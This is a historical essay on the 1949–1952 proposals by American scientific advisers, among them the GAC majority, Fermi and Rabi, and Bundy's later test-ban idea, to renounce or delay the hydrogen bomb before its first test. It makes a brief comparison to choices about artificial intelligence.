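# Proposals to Renounce the Hydrogen Bomb Before Its First Test, 1949 to 1952

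## The atomic rivalry and the hydrogen bomb question in autumn 1949

Between October 1949 and November 1952, several of the scientists who advised the United States government on nuclear weapons urged it not to build a hydrogen bomb, or at least not to test one yet. Six members of an official advisory committee wanted the United States to renounce the weapon whatever the Soviet Union did. Two others, the physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted all nations to pledge together not to develop it. In 1952 Vannevar Bush, who had directed American military research in the Second World War, argued for an agreement with Moscow not to test. But President Harry Truman had ordered the work to go ahead in January 1950, and on 1 November 1952 the United States exploded the first full-scale hydrogen device, Mike, at Enewetak in the Pacific.

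The nuclear diplomacy of the 1940s now also interests people who worry about artificial intelligence, where companies and governments may have to decide whether to renounce a dangerous capability before it exists. In *The Race to Nonproliferation*, Summerscales (2026) quotes the Los Alamos historian Nic Lewis, who asks whether AI is now where the bomb was in September 1945.

### Fission, fusion and the Super

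The bombs of 1945 worked by fission, in which heavy nuclei of uranium or plutonium split and release energy. A hydrogen bomb gets most of its power from fusion, in which light nuclei join to form heavier ones. Time's *The Atom* gave the example of hydrogen fusing into helium. Fusion needs intense heat to start, and a fission bomb was meant to provide it. In 1949 insiders called the proposed weapon "the Super".

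In November 1949, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission and his colleagues sent Truman a memorandum, *Development of a "Super" Bomb* (Lilienthal, 1949), describing the proposed weapon. A fission bomb would act as a "match" to light a mass of deuterium, a form of hydrogen that makes up about one part in five thousand of the ordinary element. The commissioners expected 100 to 1,000 times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb, enough to obliterate 100 square miles or more. Adding deuterium would make the explosion bigger, limited only by the difficulty of carrying the bomb. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) puts the price of deuterium at cents per gram, against hundreds of dollars for fission fuel.

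But nobody knew how to ignite the deuterium. Fermi and the physicist Edward Teller had discussed the idea of a hydrogen bomb at lunch in early 1942, and a small group under Teller began systematic theoretical work the next year at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. Deuterium had to reach hundreds of millions of degrees to ignite, and by February 1944 the theorists feared that it would lose heat too quickly to get that hot. Mixing in tritium, another form of hydrogen, would lower the ignition temperature. But tritium was extremely hard to produce, because making it in quantity would take reactors with far more spare neutrons than any the United States had built or planned.

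Five years later, little had changed. According to the official history of the Atomic Energy Commission, the Department of Energy's *Research*, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam and his colleagues had worked out by early 1949 how to set up a calculation that might show whether the reaction would run, but the computer they needed did not yet exist. Teller hoped to try out a thermonuclear reaction in the weapon tests planned for 1951. Even a working Super looked too heavy for an aircraft, and General James McCormack, who headed the Commission's weapons division, told Congress that a train or a ship was more likely to carry it. The commissioners expected that the only conclusive trial would be to build a bomb and set it off, which is why the first test mattered so much in the later proposals. The lack of a computer and of tritium explains the slow progress better than the lack of "intellectual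 and moral energy" in Washington that Time blamed.

The Super is easy to confuse with the booster, a more modest device that Los Alamos already planned to test in 1951 and that was not part of the 1949 dispute. The physicist Herbert York explained in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that in a booster, a large fission explosion burns a small amount of deuterium and tritium, which releases neutrons that make the fission more efficient. The result is a better atomic bomb, but without the Super's unlimited power.

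### How the United States learned of the Soviet bomb

On 29 August 1949 the Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, without announcing it. On 3 September an American weather plane on a routine flight from Japan to Alaska collected airborne dust on filters, and technicians found radioactivity on them after it landed. This was the detection system's 112th alert, and the previous 111 had all had natural causes (Burr 2009). The Air Force had begun building the system in 1947 and had made routine detection flights only since that spring.

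Laboratory analysis soon found fission products in the samples. They could have come from a bomb or a reactor accident, so the Air Force sent up every plane it could spare to collect more samples. On 9 September the director of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) sent Truman a first warning, reporting "abnormal radio-active contamination" over the North Pacific. By then the cloud was moving out over the Atlantic, and the Americans asked the British to sample it too, though the Commission's general manager feared that even telling them about it might break the law on atomic secrets. The US Navy had separately been collecting rainwater in Alaska and Washington and found debris there.

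Hundreds of samples from a broad stretch of the northern hemisphere settled the matter. They matched in composition and age, which pointed to one large, sudden fission reaction. A panel under Bush, which included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, met on 19 September and accepted that the Soviet Union had tested a bomb. The analysts could also tell that it was a plutonium bomb and date the explosion to within a few days. Sound recordings gave nothing useful at the time, although a later review found weak signals from two stations. The case therefore rested on debris collected outside Soviet territory. Later advocates of a thermonuclear test ban relied on this kind of remote detection.

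The date shocked officials in Washington. As late as 20 September, CIA analysts were repeating mid-1953 as the most probable date for a first Soviet bomb. York points out that most American atomic scientists had done better in 1945, when they guessed four or five years; the actual interval between the two countries' first tests was four years and six weeks. A few officials did not want to believe the evidence. Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson sided with them, and Truman was unsure. Truman also wanted to delay the announcement because Britain had just devalued the pound and he feared adding to the alarm. He gave way on 23 September. In *Statement by President Truman in Response to First Soviet Nuclear Test* (1949), he told the public of an "atomic explosion" in the USSR, without calling it a bomb or saying how he knew. Burr thinks the announcement probably stunned Stalin, whose government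 had not known that the Americans could detect a test from afar. Soviet spies in the British embassy later supplied the explanation.

### Who advised and who decided

Four bodies in Washington had a hand in what followed.

| Body | Its part | Main people in autumn 1949 |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) | Five civilians who ran the nuclear programme, weapons included | David Lilienthal (chairman), Sumner Pike, Henry Smyth, Gordon Dean, Lewis Strauss |
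| General Advisory Committee (GAC) | Nine scientists and engineers who advised the AEC | Oppenheimer (chairman), James Conant, Fermi, Rabi, Glenn Seaborg, Lee DuBridge, Oliver Buckley, Hartley Rowe, Cyril Smith |
| Joint Committee on Atomic Energy | Members of both houses of Congress who oversaw the AEC | Senator Brien McMahon (chairman), William Borden (staff director) |
| Joint Chiefs of Staff | The military chiefs, who set out how many weapons the forces needed | General Omar Bradley (chairman) |

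The GAC could only advise, but its technical advice had almost always prevailed, as McGeorge Bundy, later national security adviser to President Kennedy, recalled in The New York Review of Books. Oppenheimer, who had led Los Alamos during the war, dominated the committee through his experience and personality. The AEC itself had less standing than its title suggests, since Johnson kept it out of discussions of military need, arguing that a weapons producer should not advise its customer.

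The scientists' opinions of the Super shifted over the decade, and of the main figures only Teller's hardly changed. Galison and Bernstein found that Oppenheimer and Fermi favoured the weapon during the war, opposed it on moral grounds in late 1945, and favoured research on it again from 1947. Conant had doubts throughout but usually went along. Ernest Lawrence, head of the Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley, joined the moral objectors in 1945 but campaigned for the weapon in 1949.

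### The control plan of 1946

Several of these people had tried once before to stop an arms race by agreement. In early 1946 Dean Acheson, then under secretary of state, chaired a committee on the international control of atomic energy, with Bush and Conant among its members. Lilienthal led its board of consultants, and Oppenheimer provided the expertise in physics. They proposed an international authority that would own or manage the dangerous parts of the atomic industry worldwide, from uranium mines to the plants that made bomb material. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* recounts that their report deliberately left out punishment for violators to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union.

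Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier and adviser to presidents, to present the plan. In his speech to the United Nations on 14 June, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch demanded swift punishment for any country that broke the rules, with no right for the great powers to veto it. The United States would not stop making bombs or dispose of those it had until the whole system of control was working. Baruch also dismissed a treaty that merely outlawed the bomb, saying that "simple renunciation" had failed before and no one would have faith in it.

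Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which nations would first ban the possession, production and use of atomic weapons and then work out how to enforce the ban. He also wanted to keep the veto. In July, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*, he told a closed meeting that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection. Each side's plan required the other to make the first concession. The United States would have given up its bombs under Gromyko's plan before it had any means of knowing what the Soviet Union was building. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to let in foreign inspectors, and to accept punishment by a body in which it expected to be outvoted, while the United States still had its bombs.

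In December 1946 the UN's atomic commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote had no practical effect because the Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council, and by early 1947 the plan had failed.

Softer terms probably would not have saved the Baruch Plan. Oppenheimer thought, with some justification, that the American side had put forward "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement". Soviet cables in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show that in November 1946 Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies, though inside the Security Council system, where he held a veto. But he had ordered a crash programme to build his own bomb in August 1945, and forty years later Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never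 have given it up.

After this failure, officials in Washington insisted that any agreement include inspection and enforcement. On the day Truman announced the Soviet test, Acheson, by now secretary of state, warned against getting "something on paper that is not really effective", and Truman's statement called for "truly effective enforceable international control". Bundy thought the experience had scarred Acheson, Lilienthal and Oppenheimer. That autumn Oppenheimer warned George Kennan, the State Department's chief policy planner, that any scheme less binding than the existing American one would cause too much dissent inside the government to win approval in time. Anyone proposing a narrower agreement, on a single weapon that did not yet exist, had to contend with this insistence on inspection and enforcement.

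### The campaign for the Super

The AEC first responded to the Soviet test by seeking to expand its existing programme, with more uranium ore, more plutonium and a new plant at Oak Ridge that might cost $350 million. Others wanted something bolder. On 23 September Teller telephoned Oppenheimer to ask what he should do, and Oppenheimer, as Teller remembered it, told him to keep his shirt on. Six days later McMahon read the commissioners a report by Borden's staff that called for a concerted effort to build a thermonuclear weapon, which a nuclear-powered aeroplane would carry.

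Strauss drafted his own memorandum on 30 September. He argued that the Soviet test had reduced the United States' absolute advantage in atomic weapons to a relative one, which was bound to shrink, and that more fission bombs would not restore the old position. "The time has come for a quantum jump," he wrote, by which he meant an effort on the Super that would match, if necessary, the one that had produced the first atomic bombs. He found the other commissioners in Washington open-minded but unconvinced. On 5 October, after a long meeting on budgets and building schedules left no time for the subject, he sent the paper to Lilienthal. Strauss (1949), in *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, took credit for starting the debate, and Bundy counts his memorandum as the first recorded recommendation, although Borden's report was a day older than the draft. But Strauss had a way into the White House.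 Over lunch on 5 October he described the Super to Admiral Sidney Souers, Truman's senior aide on national security. Souers found afterwards that the President seemed never to have heard of it and wanted the question brought to him quickly.

The next day, in Berkeley, the chemist Wendell Latimer persuaded Lawrence that the Soviet Union might build a thermonuclear weapon first. Lawrence took his colleague Luis Alvarez to Los Alamos to see Teller, where they found that there was no design to build. That evening, in an Albuquerque hotel, Teller suggested that they press for a large new reactor to make tritium, since a Super would surely need a great deal of it. The reactor would use heavy water instead of graphite as its moderator, the material that slows the neutrons.

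Lawrence and Alvarez reached Washington on 8 October. Over the next three days they talked to AEC staff, the Pentagon's atomic energy officials and McMahon, who already agreed with them. Lilienthal later recorded his distaste for their enthusiasm. In New York they called on Rabi, who welcomed them and seemed pleased by their interest, but three weeks later he signed a statement calling the Super evil. After that visit, Lawrence lobbied the military, hoping that the Joint Chiefs would declare a formal requirement for the Super. On 17 October McMahon asked the AEC for a special report on what it was doing to develop the weapon.

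Strauss had asked for the GAC's opinion in his memorandum. Lilienthal had already telephoned Oppenheimer to arrange a special meeting, hoping that the committee would put the enthusiasts' proposals in perspective. Fermi was in Italy, so the meeting had to wait until the end of the month. In the meantime Oppenheimer consulted others. He wrote to Conant on 21 October that the technical prospects were not much better than they had been seven years before, and that he doubted whether "the miserable thing" would work or could reach a target "except by ox cart". He thought it would be folly to oppose exploring the weapon, but he was troubled that congressmen and officers had seized on the Super as the way to save the country.

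The AEC's formal request, which Pike signed as acting chairman, was much broader than the campaigners would have liked. The AEC asked what it should start, stop or curtail for the common defence, and put civil defence and the new production plants first. It also asked whether the nation would use the Super if it could build one, and what the weapon would be worth compared with the fission bombs the nation already had. The committee took up those questions on Friday 28 October without Seaborg, who was in Sweden.

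## The committee majority's case for never building it

Kennan opened the Friday session by describing the situation in the Soviet Union. Hans Bethe, who had led the theorists at wartime Los Alamos, then went through the technical obstacles to the Super. Robert Serber, the leading theorist at Lawrence's laboratory, came to argue for the neutron-producing reactor that Lawrence wanted. Galison and Bernstein found that Serber already believed the Super as then conceived would never work and was glad not to have to discuss it.

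On Saturday morning the five AEC commissioners joined the committee to hear General Bradley and other officers. They discussed whether the United States would launch an atomic attack if the Soviet Union moved into Europe, knowing that Russian bombs might then fall on London. The officers called that a close question, and Lilienthal guessed in his diary that they meant no. The prospect of a Super made their eyes light up, he wrote, but Bradley thought its chief value would be "psychological". The officers gave the AEC little help in judging the weapon's worth, since they had apparently not agreed on which Soviet targets would need one or how many fission bombs they would give up for it.

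The members debated the Super that afternoon. Lilienthal recorded that Conant was flatly against it "on moral grounds", a phrase he later cut from the published diary. Rowe agreed with Conant: "We built one Frankenstein." Buckley saw no moral difference between one bomb and another several times bigger, and Conant answered that there were grades of morality. Fermi thought the country had to explore the weapon and could decide afterwards whether to use it. Rabi expected the government to go ahead anyway and wondered only who would be willing to join. By Sunday Fermi and Rabi had changed their positions, and all eight members present opposed an all-out effort. Six of them, including Buckley, wanted unconditional renunciation, while Fermi and Rabi proposed a pledge open to all nations.

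Seaborg might have dissented. In a letter to Oppenheimer on 14 October, reprinted in *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (Polenberg, 2002), he deplored the prospect of a tremendous effort on the Super but said he had been "unable to come to the conclusion that we should not" make one. He would need to hear good arguments before he had the courage to recommend against it. He was more definite that the committee should heartily endorse Lawrence's reactor and that secrecy should be reduced. Decades later he told an interviewer that he had kept the tone conciliatory because he hoped to persuade Oppenheimer.

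The committee's report mentions Seaborg's absence but not his letter. In 1954, Oppenheimer testified to the AEC board reviewing his security clearance that the committee had received no communication from Seaborg. The board's lawyer, Roger Robb, then produced the letter from Oppenheimer's own files. Oppenheimer said he had forgotten it and would normally have read such a letter aloud to the members. Galison and Bernstein doubt that so weak an endorsement would have changed anyone's mind. They are probably right, but Oppenheimer left out a member who leaned toward building the bomb when he spoke of the committee's "surprising unanimity."

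### What the eight agreed on

The report that the General Advisory Committee (1949) sent to Lilienthal on 30 October has three parts, written mainly by Oppenheimer, and two annexes in which the members gave their separate recommendations.

In Part I the committee asked for more nuclear weapons. The members were not satisfied that the country was producing enough fissionable material, and they told the AEC not to dismiss new plants just because they were expensive. They wanted more work on tactical atomic weapons, for use against armies in the field, and strongly favoured the booster if the 1951 tests went well. They also wanted work to start promptly on reactors that would supply spare neutrons. This was close to what Lawrence had been lobbying for, although the committee suggested that the Argonne National Laboratory design the reactors rather than Berkeley. Since the reactors could make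 tritium for a Super, the majority added that the AEC and its contractors must not regard them as a step towards one.

These requests fit Conant's view of the Soviet threat. Bundy wrote in The New York Review of Books that Conant thought the right reply to the Soviet bomb was conscription and stronger conventional forces, and feared that the country would neglect both if it relied on the Super. His opposition was therefore partly strategic, though little of this reasoning appears in the annex he drafted.

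According to Part II, to build a Super the country would have to produce tritium, reduce the very large uncertainties in the theory, engineer a design, and then test whether a fission bomb would ignite a mixture of deuterium and tritium. Like the commissioners, the members thought only a test could show whether a design worked, and they warned that many tests might be needed, either to develop a usable weapon or to establish that none was possible. They still gave "an imaginative and concerted attack" a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years.

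The committee did not reject the Super as impossible. In closed session in 1954, Oppenheimer told the board that the members "did not like the weapon, not that it couldn't be made" (U.S. Atomic Energy Commission, *Classified Testimony of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, 1954). The technical finding still mattered to the argument, because if nobody could learn whether a Super worked without building and firing one, then a serious programme to explore it was already a programme to develop it. On that view, Fermi's position on Saturday, to explore first and decide about use later, is harder to hold. The members conceded that theoretical work would have some value, though it could not be decisive. The majority could have proposed continuing the theoretical work without a test, but they did not.

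The members also considered how the Super might be delivered, since only delivery limited its size. An aircraft could probably carry a bomb some hundreds of times as powerful as existing ones, and a ship or submarine could carry one of any size.

In Part III, all eight members hoped that the world could avoid these weapons, were reluctant to see the United States take the initiative in developing them, and thought it wrong "at the present moment" to commit the country to an all-out effort. They disagreed over the commitment not to build them. The majority wanted it to be "unqualified", while the others wanted it to depend on the Soviet response to a proposal.

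They also recommended that the government release enough information for a public statement. The statement could name deuterium as the main source of energy and describe the destruction a Super would cause, without mentioning the ignition mechanism or tritium. Conant had argued for this on Saturday because he thought the country's view of the moral issue would determine whether a decision to build lasted. Lilienthal privately doubted that Truman would agree.

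### Size and slaughter

Conant wrote the majority annex, and Oppenheimer, DuBridge, Rowe, Smith and Buckley signed it with him. They argued mainly that the bomb's dangers to mankind wholly outweighed any military advantage. They described a weapon with 100 to 1,000 times the energy of existing atomic bombs and 20 to 100 times the area of damage.

The second range is much lower than the first because of geometry. A blast spreads out in three dimensions, so the distance at which it can still knock down a building grows roughly as the cube root of the energy released. The damaged ground is roughly a circle, whose area grows as the square of that distance. Area therefore grows as the energy to the power 2/3:

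area ∝ (energy^1/3)² = energy^2/3

Taking one existing atomic bomb as the unit:

| Energy | Radius of damage | Area of damage | Area per unit of energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 22 | 0.22 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 100 | 0.10 |

A very large bomb wastes most of its energy on ground it has already flattened, but its radioactive products increase in direct proportion to the deuterium burned. The six members of the majority said they were alarmed by the possible global effects of the radioactivity from even a few Supers.

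DuBridge used the same rule in a letter to Lilienthal on 5 December to question what the military would gain. A Super with 1,000 times the energy of an atomic bomb would cover 100 times the area, but he thought about thirty atomic bombs could do the job on any realistic target. Each Super would need the fissionable material of four atomic bombs, and making its tritium would take up reactor time that could have produced material for four more. It would therefore replace thirty atomic bombs but use resources that could have made eight. After allowing for the other time and effort required, he estimated that a Super would destroy only two to three times as much area for the same resources. The estimate depends heavily on the figure of thirty. If there had been targets big enough to use the whole area, a Super would have replaced 100 bombs with the resources for eight, a more than twelvefold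 gain. DuBridge admitted that one bomb would be easier to deliver than thirty, though he expected the escort force to be about the same size.

The six based their moral conclusion on the weapon's size. They argued that the only reason to develop a Super was to be able to devastate a vast area with one bomb, so using it would mean deciding "to slaughter a vast number of civilians". Because its power had no inherent limit, they thought it might become "a weapon of genocide". This argument relied on a judgment in Part II that smaller hydrogen bombs were possible but had no chance of competing with fission bombs on cost. If only enormous hydrogen bombs were worth having, the only targets big enough for them were cities and their surroundings. When Oppenheimer read out the committee's views on cost in 1954, he said he did not claim they showed good foresight.

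Senator McMahon attacked the moral argument in a letter to Truman on 21 November. He saw no moral difference between one big explosion and many smaller ones that did equal damage. By his figures, conventional raids on Hamburg and Tokyo had each killed more people than the Hiroshima bomb. If 143 fission bombs could destroy the same 1,000 square miles as one Super, he asked, did it matter morally whether the destruction took hours or weeks? In January the Joint Chiefs added that they did not intend to destroy large cities for their own sake and would attack only the targets a war required.

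McMahon had found a real difficulty in the majority's position. DuBridge argued that thirty ordinary bombs could do nearly everything a Super could. The stronger that argument is, the weaker is the annex's claim that the Super belongs to "a totally different category". The majority's claim about limits holds up best. Enough smaller bombs could match a Super of any given size, as McMahon's case required, but each additional bomb needed scarce fissionable material and another aircraft. Enlarging a Super carried in a ship's hold required only more deuterium. DuBridge thought delivery by ship would favour the Soviet Union, which had far fewer important port cities to lose.

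DuBridge also answered people who asked how a country that relied on atomic bombs could object to a bigger one. He said that a great step forward in weapons of terror could only worsen the country's moral position, whatever that position was, so nobody had to show that the atomic bomb was moral and the Super immoral.

### World opinion and reprisal

The six also believed that owning the Super would harm the United States. They expected reasonable people everywhere to see a weapon of unlimited power as an intolerable threat to the future of the human race, and thought the psychological effect would be "adverse". Bradley had expected the psychological effect to be the weapon's main benefit, and in January the Joint Chiefs predicted that it would reassure allies and the American public. Neither side had much evidence, because nobody outside a small circle yet knew that the weapon was being considered.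 DuBridge pointed to experience with the atomic bomb. The American bomb had not made the Soviet government give way to American demands, and the Soviet bomb had not made Americans lose their composure. He doubted that a larger bomb would change much, except perhaps by helping Soviet propaganda about American warmongering.

The six wrote in the annex that it was by no means certain the Russians would have a Super within ten years. They argued that an American programme would not deter the Russians from trying to build one. If the Russians succeeded and used it, they argued, the large American stock of atomic bombs could deliver reprisals "comparably effective to the use of a super".

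This last premise has held up better than most of the others, and York later defended the committee's opposition as basically correct in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*. DuBridge's figures also support it. If thirty atomic bombs could destroy any realistic target as well as a Super could, a country with plenty of them would lose little military strength by not having a Super. Galison and Bernstein fairly complain that the members never debated the point. A renunciation that depended on Soviet restraint implied that America would need the Super if the Soviet Union built one, while the six implied that it would not, and neither group explained why the other was wrong.

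If atomic bombs were enough for reprisal, the United States could safely renounce the Super whatever the Soviet Union did, and any good effect on Soviet policy would be an added benefit. If they were not enough, the case for unconditional renunciation depended on the Soviet Union following the American example.

### Would Moscow follow an example?

The annex ends with the hope that by holding back the United States could provide "by example some limitations on the totality of war". The six did not write that the Soviet government would respond in kind, but Oppenheimer went further at lunch on Saturday with Serber and Alvarez. Alvarez, who had not been invited to the meeting, remembered Oppenheimer telling him that if the United States built the Super, the Soviet Union would too, and that if it did not, the Soviet Union would not. Alvarez went back to California thinking that the programme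 was dead.

Acheson could not accept this. That autumn he listened to Oppenheimer, an old friend, for an hour and a half. Gordon Arneson, Acheson's assistant for atomic energy, recalled in an interview for WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* that Acheson said afterwards he had not understood a thing Oppenheimer was saying, and asked, "How can you expect a paranoid adversary to disarm by example?" Arneson gave the interview long after the event and had himself advised Acheson to go ahead with the weapon, but he had published nearly the same words in 1969, and they fit what Acheson did. After the conversation Oppenheimer apparently despaired of stopping the Super and dropped a plan to appeal to Truman in person. McMahon was blunter, and told Truman that the idea of "disarmament by example" smacked of appeasement.

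Acheson also heard Conant and was no more convinced. Bundy, who sympathized with the scientists and later became Oppenheimer's friend, concluded that neither Oppenheimer nor Conant ever gave solid reasons for the hope.

The nearest thing to a reply is in Oppenheimer's testimony to the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission board in 1954. He said that the Soviet atomic effort had been "quite imitative", and that he and his friends had therefore expected Soviet thermonuclear work to be imitative as well. It followed that the United States "should not set the pace". This is a better argument than the one Acheson thought he was hearing, because it depends only on Soviet planners funding whatever the Americans had shown to be worthwhile, not on Stalin being moved by American virtue. In December the committee's majority had endorsed a related argument by its secretary, John Manley, that American development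 would inevitably help the Soviet Union towards the weapon.

But the Americans had, to some extent, already given Soviet planners a project to imitate well before Truman decided anything. Los Alamos had held a conference on the Super in April 1946, at which Teller and his colleagues judged that the weapon would probably work. One participant was Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the British team who was spying for the Soviet Union. The committee could not have allowed for this, since Fuchs confessed only in late January 1950. An imitative rival might also take a public renunciation as confirmation that the weapon was worth investigating, particularly if the statement named deuterium as its source of energy.

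Oppenheimer had largely given up the argument by 1954. He told the board it was now clearer to him that stopping the Russians had probably been "wholly beyond our power". He still thought that keeping the weapon out of both sides' hands would have been very valuable, because the United States was far more vulnerable to it and far less likely to use it first. That is a good reason to want Soviet restraint but not evidence that it was likely. DuBridge had claimed less from the start. He wrote in his December letter that an offer to renounce the Super might give the world some hope, and that even a slim hope "would be worth some cost". Someone who believed, as he did, that the Super added little to American strength could reasonably take that chance. Acheson thought a Soviet lead in hydrogen bombs would be a tremendous blow to American foreign policy, so for him acting on the same slim hope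 meant taking a very large risk.

### Oppenheimer and the word "never"

Conant seems to have influenced Oppenheimer more than Oppenheimer influenced him. Nine days before he signed the annex, Oppenheimer had written to Conant that it would be folly to oppose exploring the Super, and Robb suggested in 1954 that this letter was an attempt to influence Conant. But Galison and Bernstein, relying on Teller's testimony, date to early October a message from Conant telling Oppenheimer that the bomb would be built "over my dead body". Bethe, DuBridge and Rabi all remembered Conant as the leader of the opposition. On 31 October Lilienthal telephoned Conant to congratulate him, and said that without his firmness the committee might well have favoured the Super. In a 1957 interview, Oppenheimer recalled Conant saying that he just would not have the weapon, and that churches and other groups could be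 expected to approve of a firm stand. Oppenheimer also suggested that going along with Conant had been a mistake.

Bundy also offers an explanation he calls polarization. He thinks the lobbying of Lawrence, Teller and Strauss so disgusted Oppenheimer that he adopted a sweeping opposition that was "logically weak and politically unappealing". The October letter, in which Oppenheimer was already calling Lawrence and Teller "promoters", gives this some support. There is better evidence for Conant's influence, though, and Oppenheimer would have been easier for Conant to win over if he was already annoyed with the other side.

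How far Oppenheimer had moved became an issue at the 1954 hearing. His defenders could say that he had opposed only a crash programme, a rushed effort with overriding priority, and had never objected to the Super itself. Robb quoted the annex to him, "We believe a super bomb should never be produced," and asked whether he read that as opposing only a crash programme. According to Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, he answered, "No. It opposed the program."

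He tried to soften the word "never", pointing out that he had not written it and saying he had meant only that the world would be better without hydrogen bombs. He also claimed that the members had told the AEC commissioners at the time that their opposition could not be "unqualified and permanent". If the country had learned that the enemy was up to something, he said, the committee could not have prevented production. The annex slightly supports him, because the sentence after "never" refers to avoiding a demonstration of the weapon "until the present climate of world opinion changes". But Part III, which he wrote, describes the majority's commitment as unqualified and contrasts it with one that depended on the Soviet response. If the six did privately accept that Soviet work on the Super would release the United States from its promise, their position was much closer to Fermi and Rabi's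 than readers of the report could have known.

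## Fermi and Rabi's pledge open to all nations

The opinion Fermi and Rabi signed is about 400 words long. Most of it condemns the Super, in harsher terms than Conant used for the majority, and only the last four sentences deal with what the United States should do.

### The condemnation and the pledge

Fermi and Rabi began their annex to the General Advisory Committee report by claiming that a decision on the Super could not be separated from broad national policy. This was a bold opening for technical advisers, and Rabi had to account for it in his 1954 testimony, which Polenberg reprints. He said the committee often chose its own subjects and did not mind if the AEC ignored its suggestions. He could no longer explain why they had thought it appropriate to advise on politics, but said that "we thought so."

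Fermi and Rabi thought a Super would have an advantage over ordinary atomic bombs only if it released 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. It would then destroy 150 to about 1,000 square miles, or more. No military target is that large. The effects would resemble a great natural catastrophe, and in practice the weapon would be "almost one of genocide".

Fermi and Rabi then argued that no ethical principle that grants individuality and dignity to every human being, even one living in an enemy country, could justify using the weapon. They expected other peoples to see this too and to think worse of the United States for using it. Unlike the majority, they also considered what would follow the war, warning that victory by such means would leave hatreds lasting for generations and large areas uninhabitable for a long time. Because the weapon's power had no limit, they believed that its existence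 and even the knowledge of how to build it endangered humanity, and they called it an evil thing "considered in any light".

Fermi and Rabi concluded that the President should tell the American public and the world that it was wrong on "fundamental ethical principles" to start a programme to develop the Super. At the same time, he should invite the nations of the world to join the United States in a "solemn pledge" not to develop or build weapons of this kind.

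The last two sentences of the annex concern cheating on the pledge. Fermi and Rabi thought it highly probable that, even without "control machinery", available physical means could detect another power's work at an advanced stage leading to a test. They added that the American stock of atomic bombs was enough for "military" retaliation against "the production or use" of a Super.

The Fermi–Rabi proposal broke sharply with the Baruch Plan. No inspector would enter the Soviet Union, and the United States would respond to a violation with weapons it already had.

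Taken literally, the word "production" meant that Fermi and Rabi were ready to bomb a country for building a weapon it had not used, whereas the majority had written only of reprisals for the use of a Super. McMahon, who thought the committee's report "suicidal", had a similar idea. Galison and Bernstein found that by mid-November he favoured some form of ultimatum, under which the United States might attack the Soviet Union if it tried to develop the weapon. Fermi and Rabi had just denounced the mass killing of enemy civilians and they put the word "military" in quotation marks, so they more probably meant that a broken pledge would not leave the United States helpless. But they did not explain what the United States should do if it detected a Soviet test.

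### Was American restraint conditional?

Fermi and Rabi did not write anywhere in the annex that the United States should build the Super if others refused the pledge. They wanted other nations to "join us", as if the American promise would already be in force. York wrote in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that they only "loosely coupled" an American renunciation with the worldwide pledge. Their moral language also suggests an unconditional promise, since a weapon they considered evil in any light would still be evil if the Soviet Union refused to join.

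In Part III of the main report, Oppenheimer wrote that the minority wanted the commitment to depend on the Soviet response. The minority can only have been Fermi and Rabi, and Bundy remarked that Oppenheimer had stated their idea more clearly than they did.

Fermi and Rabi both confirmed under oath that their opposition to building the hydrogen bomb had been conditional. Fermi recalled that the committee had divided over whether to establish a policy of not going ahead or to accept that "some circumstances could make us go ahead". He had thought it might be easier to reach an international agreement against something that did not yet exist, so the United States should "try to outlaw the thing before it was born" and, if that failed, go ahead with considerable regret. Rabi remembered an opportunity for the President to make a political gesture that would strengthen the country's moral position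 if it later decided to build the weapon. "Depending on the reaction," he said, "we would go ahead or not".

Fermi and Rabi were testifying on behalf of Oppenheimer, whose opposition to the hydrogen bomb was one of the charges against him, so they had a motive to make the committee's advice sound less absolute. Fermi also warned that his memory was partly vivid and partly uncertain. The conditional reading is still the better one, because Oppenheimer wrote Part III on the weekend of the meeting, when nobody had such a motive. Rabi also testified that Oppenheimer summarised the committee's discussions so faithfully that members rarely corrected him.

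Beginning a programme only after a rival has refused to stop is arguably consistent, at least partly, with Fermi and Rabi's moral condemnation, because they called it wrong to "initiate" one. Still, a President who took their advice and denounced the weapon on ethical principle in the winter might have had to order it that summer.

The condition remained vague. Oppenheimer wrote of a Soviet response to a proposal, Fermi remembered a failure to agree, and the annex mentions only a test. A refusal might come within a week, while negotiations could last for years without anyone declaring them over, and a Soviet test might be even further off. Rabi added to the uncertainty in 1954 with the phrase "whatever going ahead were to mean".

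It is also unclear what America would have gained by going ahead. On 3 December 1949 Fermi wrote to Oppenheimer that he preferred the atomic bomb on technical grounds, except for destroying heavy structures on a large scale. He also considered it more selective and flexible, and did not think the Super would much increase the damage the country could do to an enemy. If he was right, the reasons for matching a Soviet Super were mainly political. Fermi was never sure of his position, and told the board that even with five years of hindsight he was still uncertain what would have been wise.

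Rabi's later recollections help explain his motives but not the terms of the pledge, which he did not mention when Moyers interviewed him late in life for *I. I. Rabi*. He remembered concluding from the Soviet atomic bomb that a country that is ahead cannot stay ahead. That belief would have given him good reason to seek an agreement while the United States still had a lead. He also recalled that some of his friends wanted to press on with the Super, which seemed the natural course, but Conant told him that it would "just louse up the world even more". In early October 1949, however, Rabi had wanted to win back the American lead and had leaned towards Lawrence and Alvarez's view of how to do so.

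### Bundy's thermonuclear test ban

There is no record of anyone asking Fermi or Rabi to develop their proposal. Bundy tried to develop it in The New York Review of Books in 1982. He suggested that the United States could have offered the Soviet Union an agreement that neither government would conduct a test explosion involving thermonuclear reactions "large enough to enter the international atmosphere". Both sides would have continued theoretical work, and neither would have had to admit inspectors.

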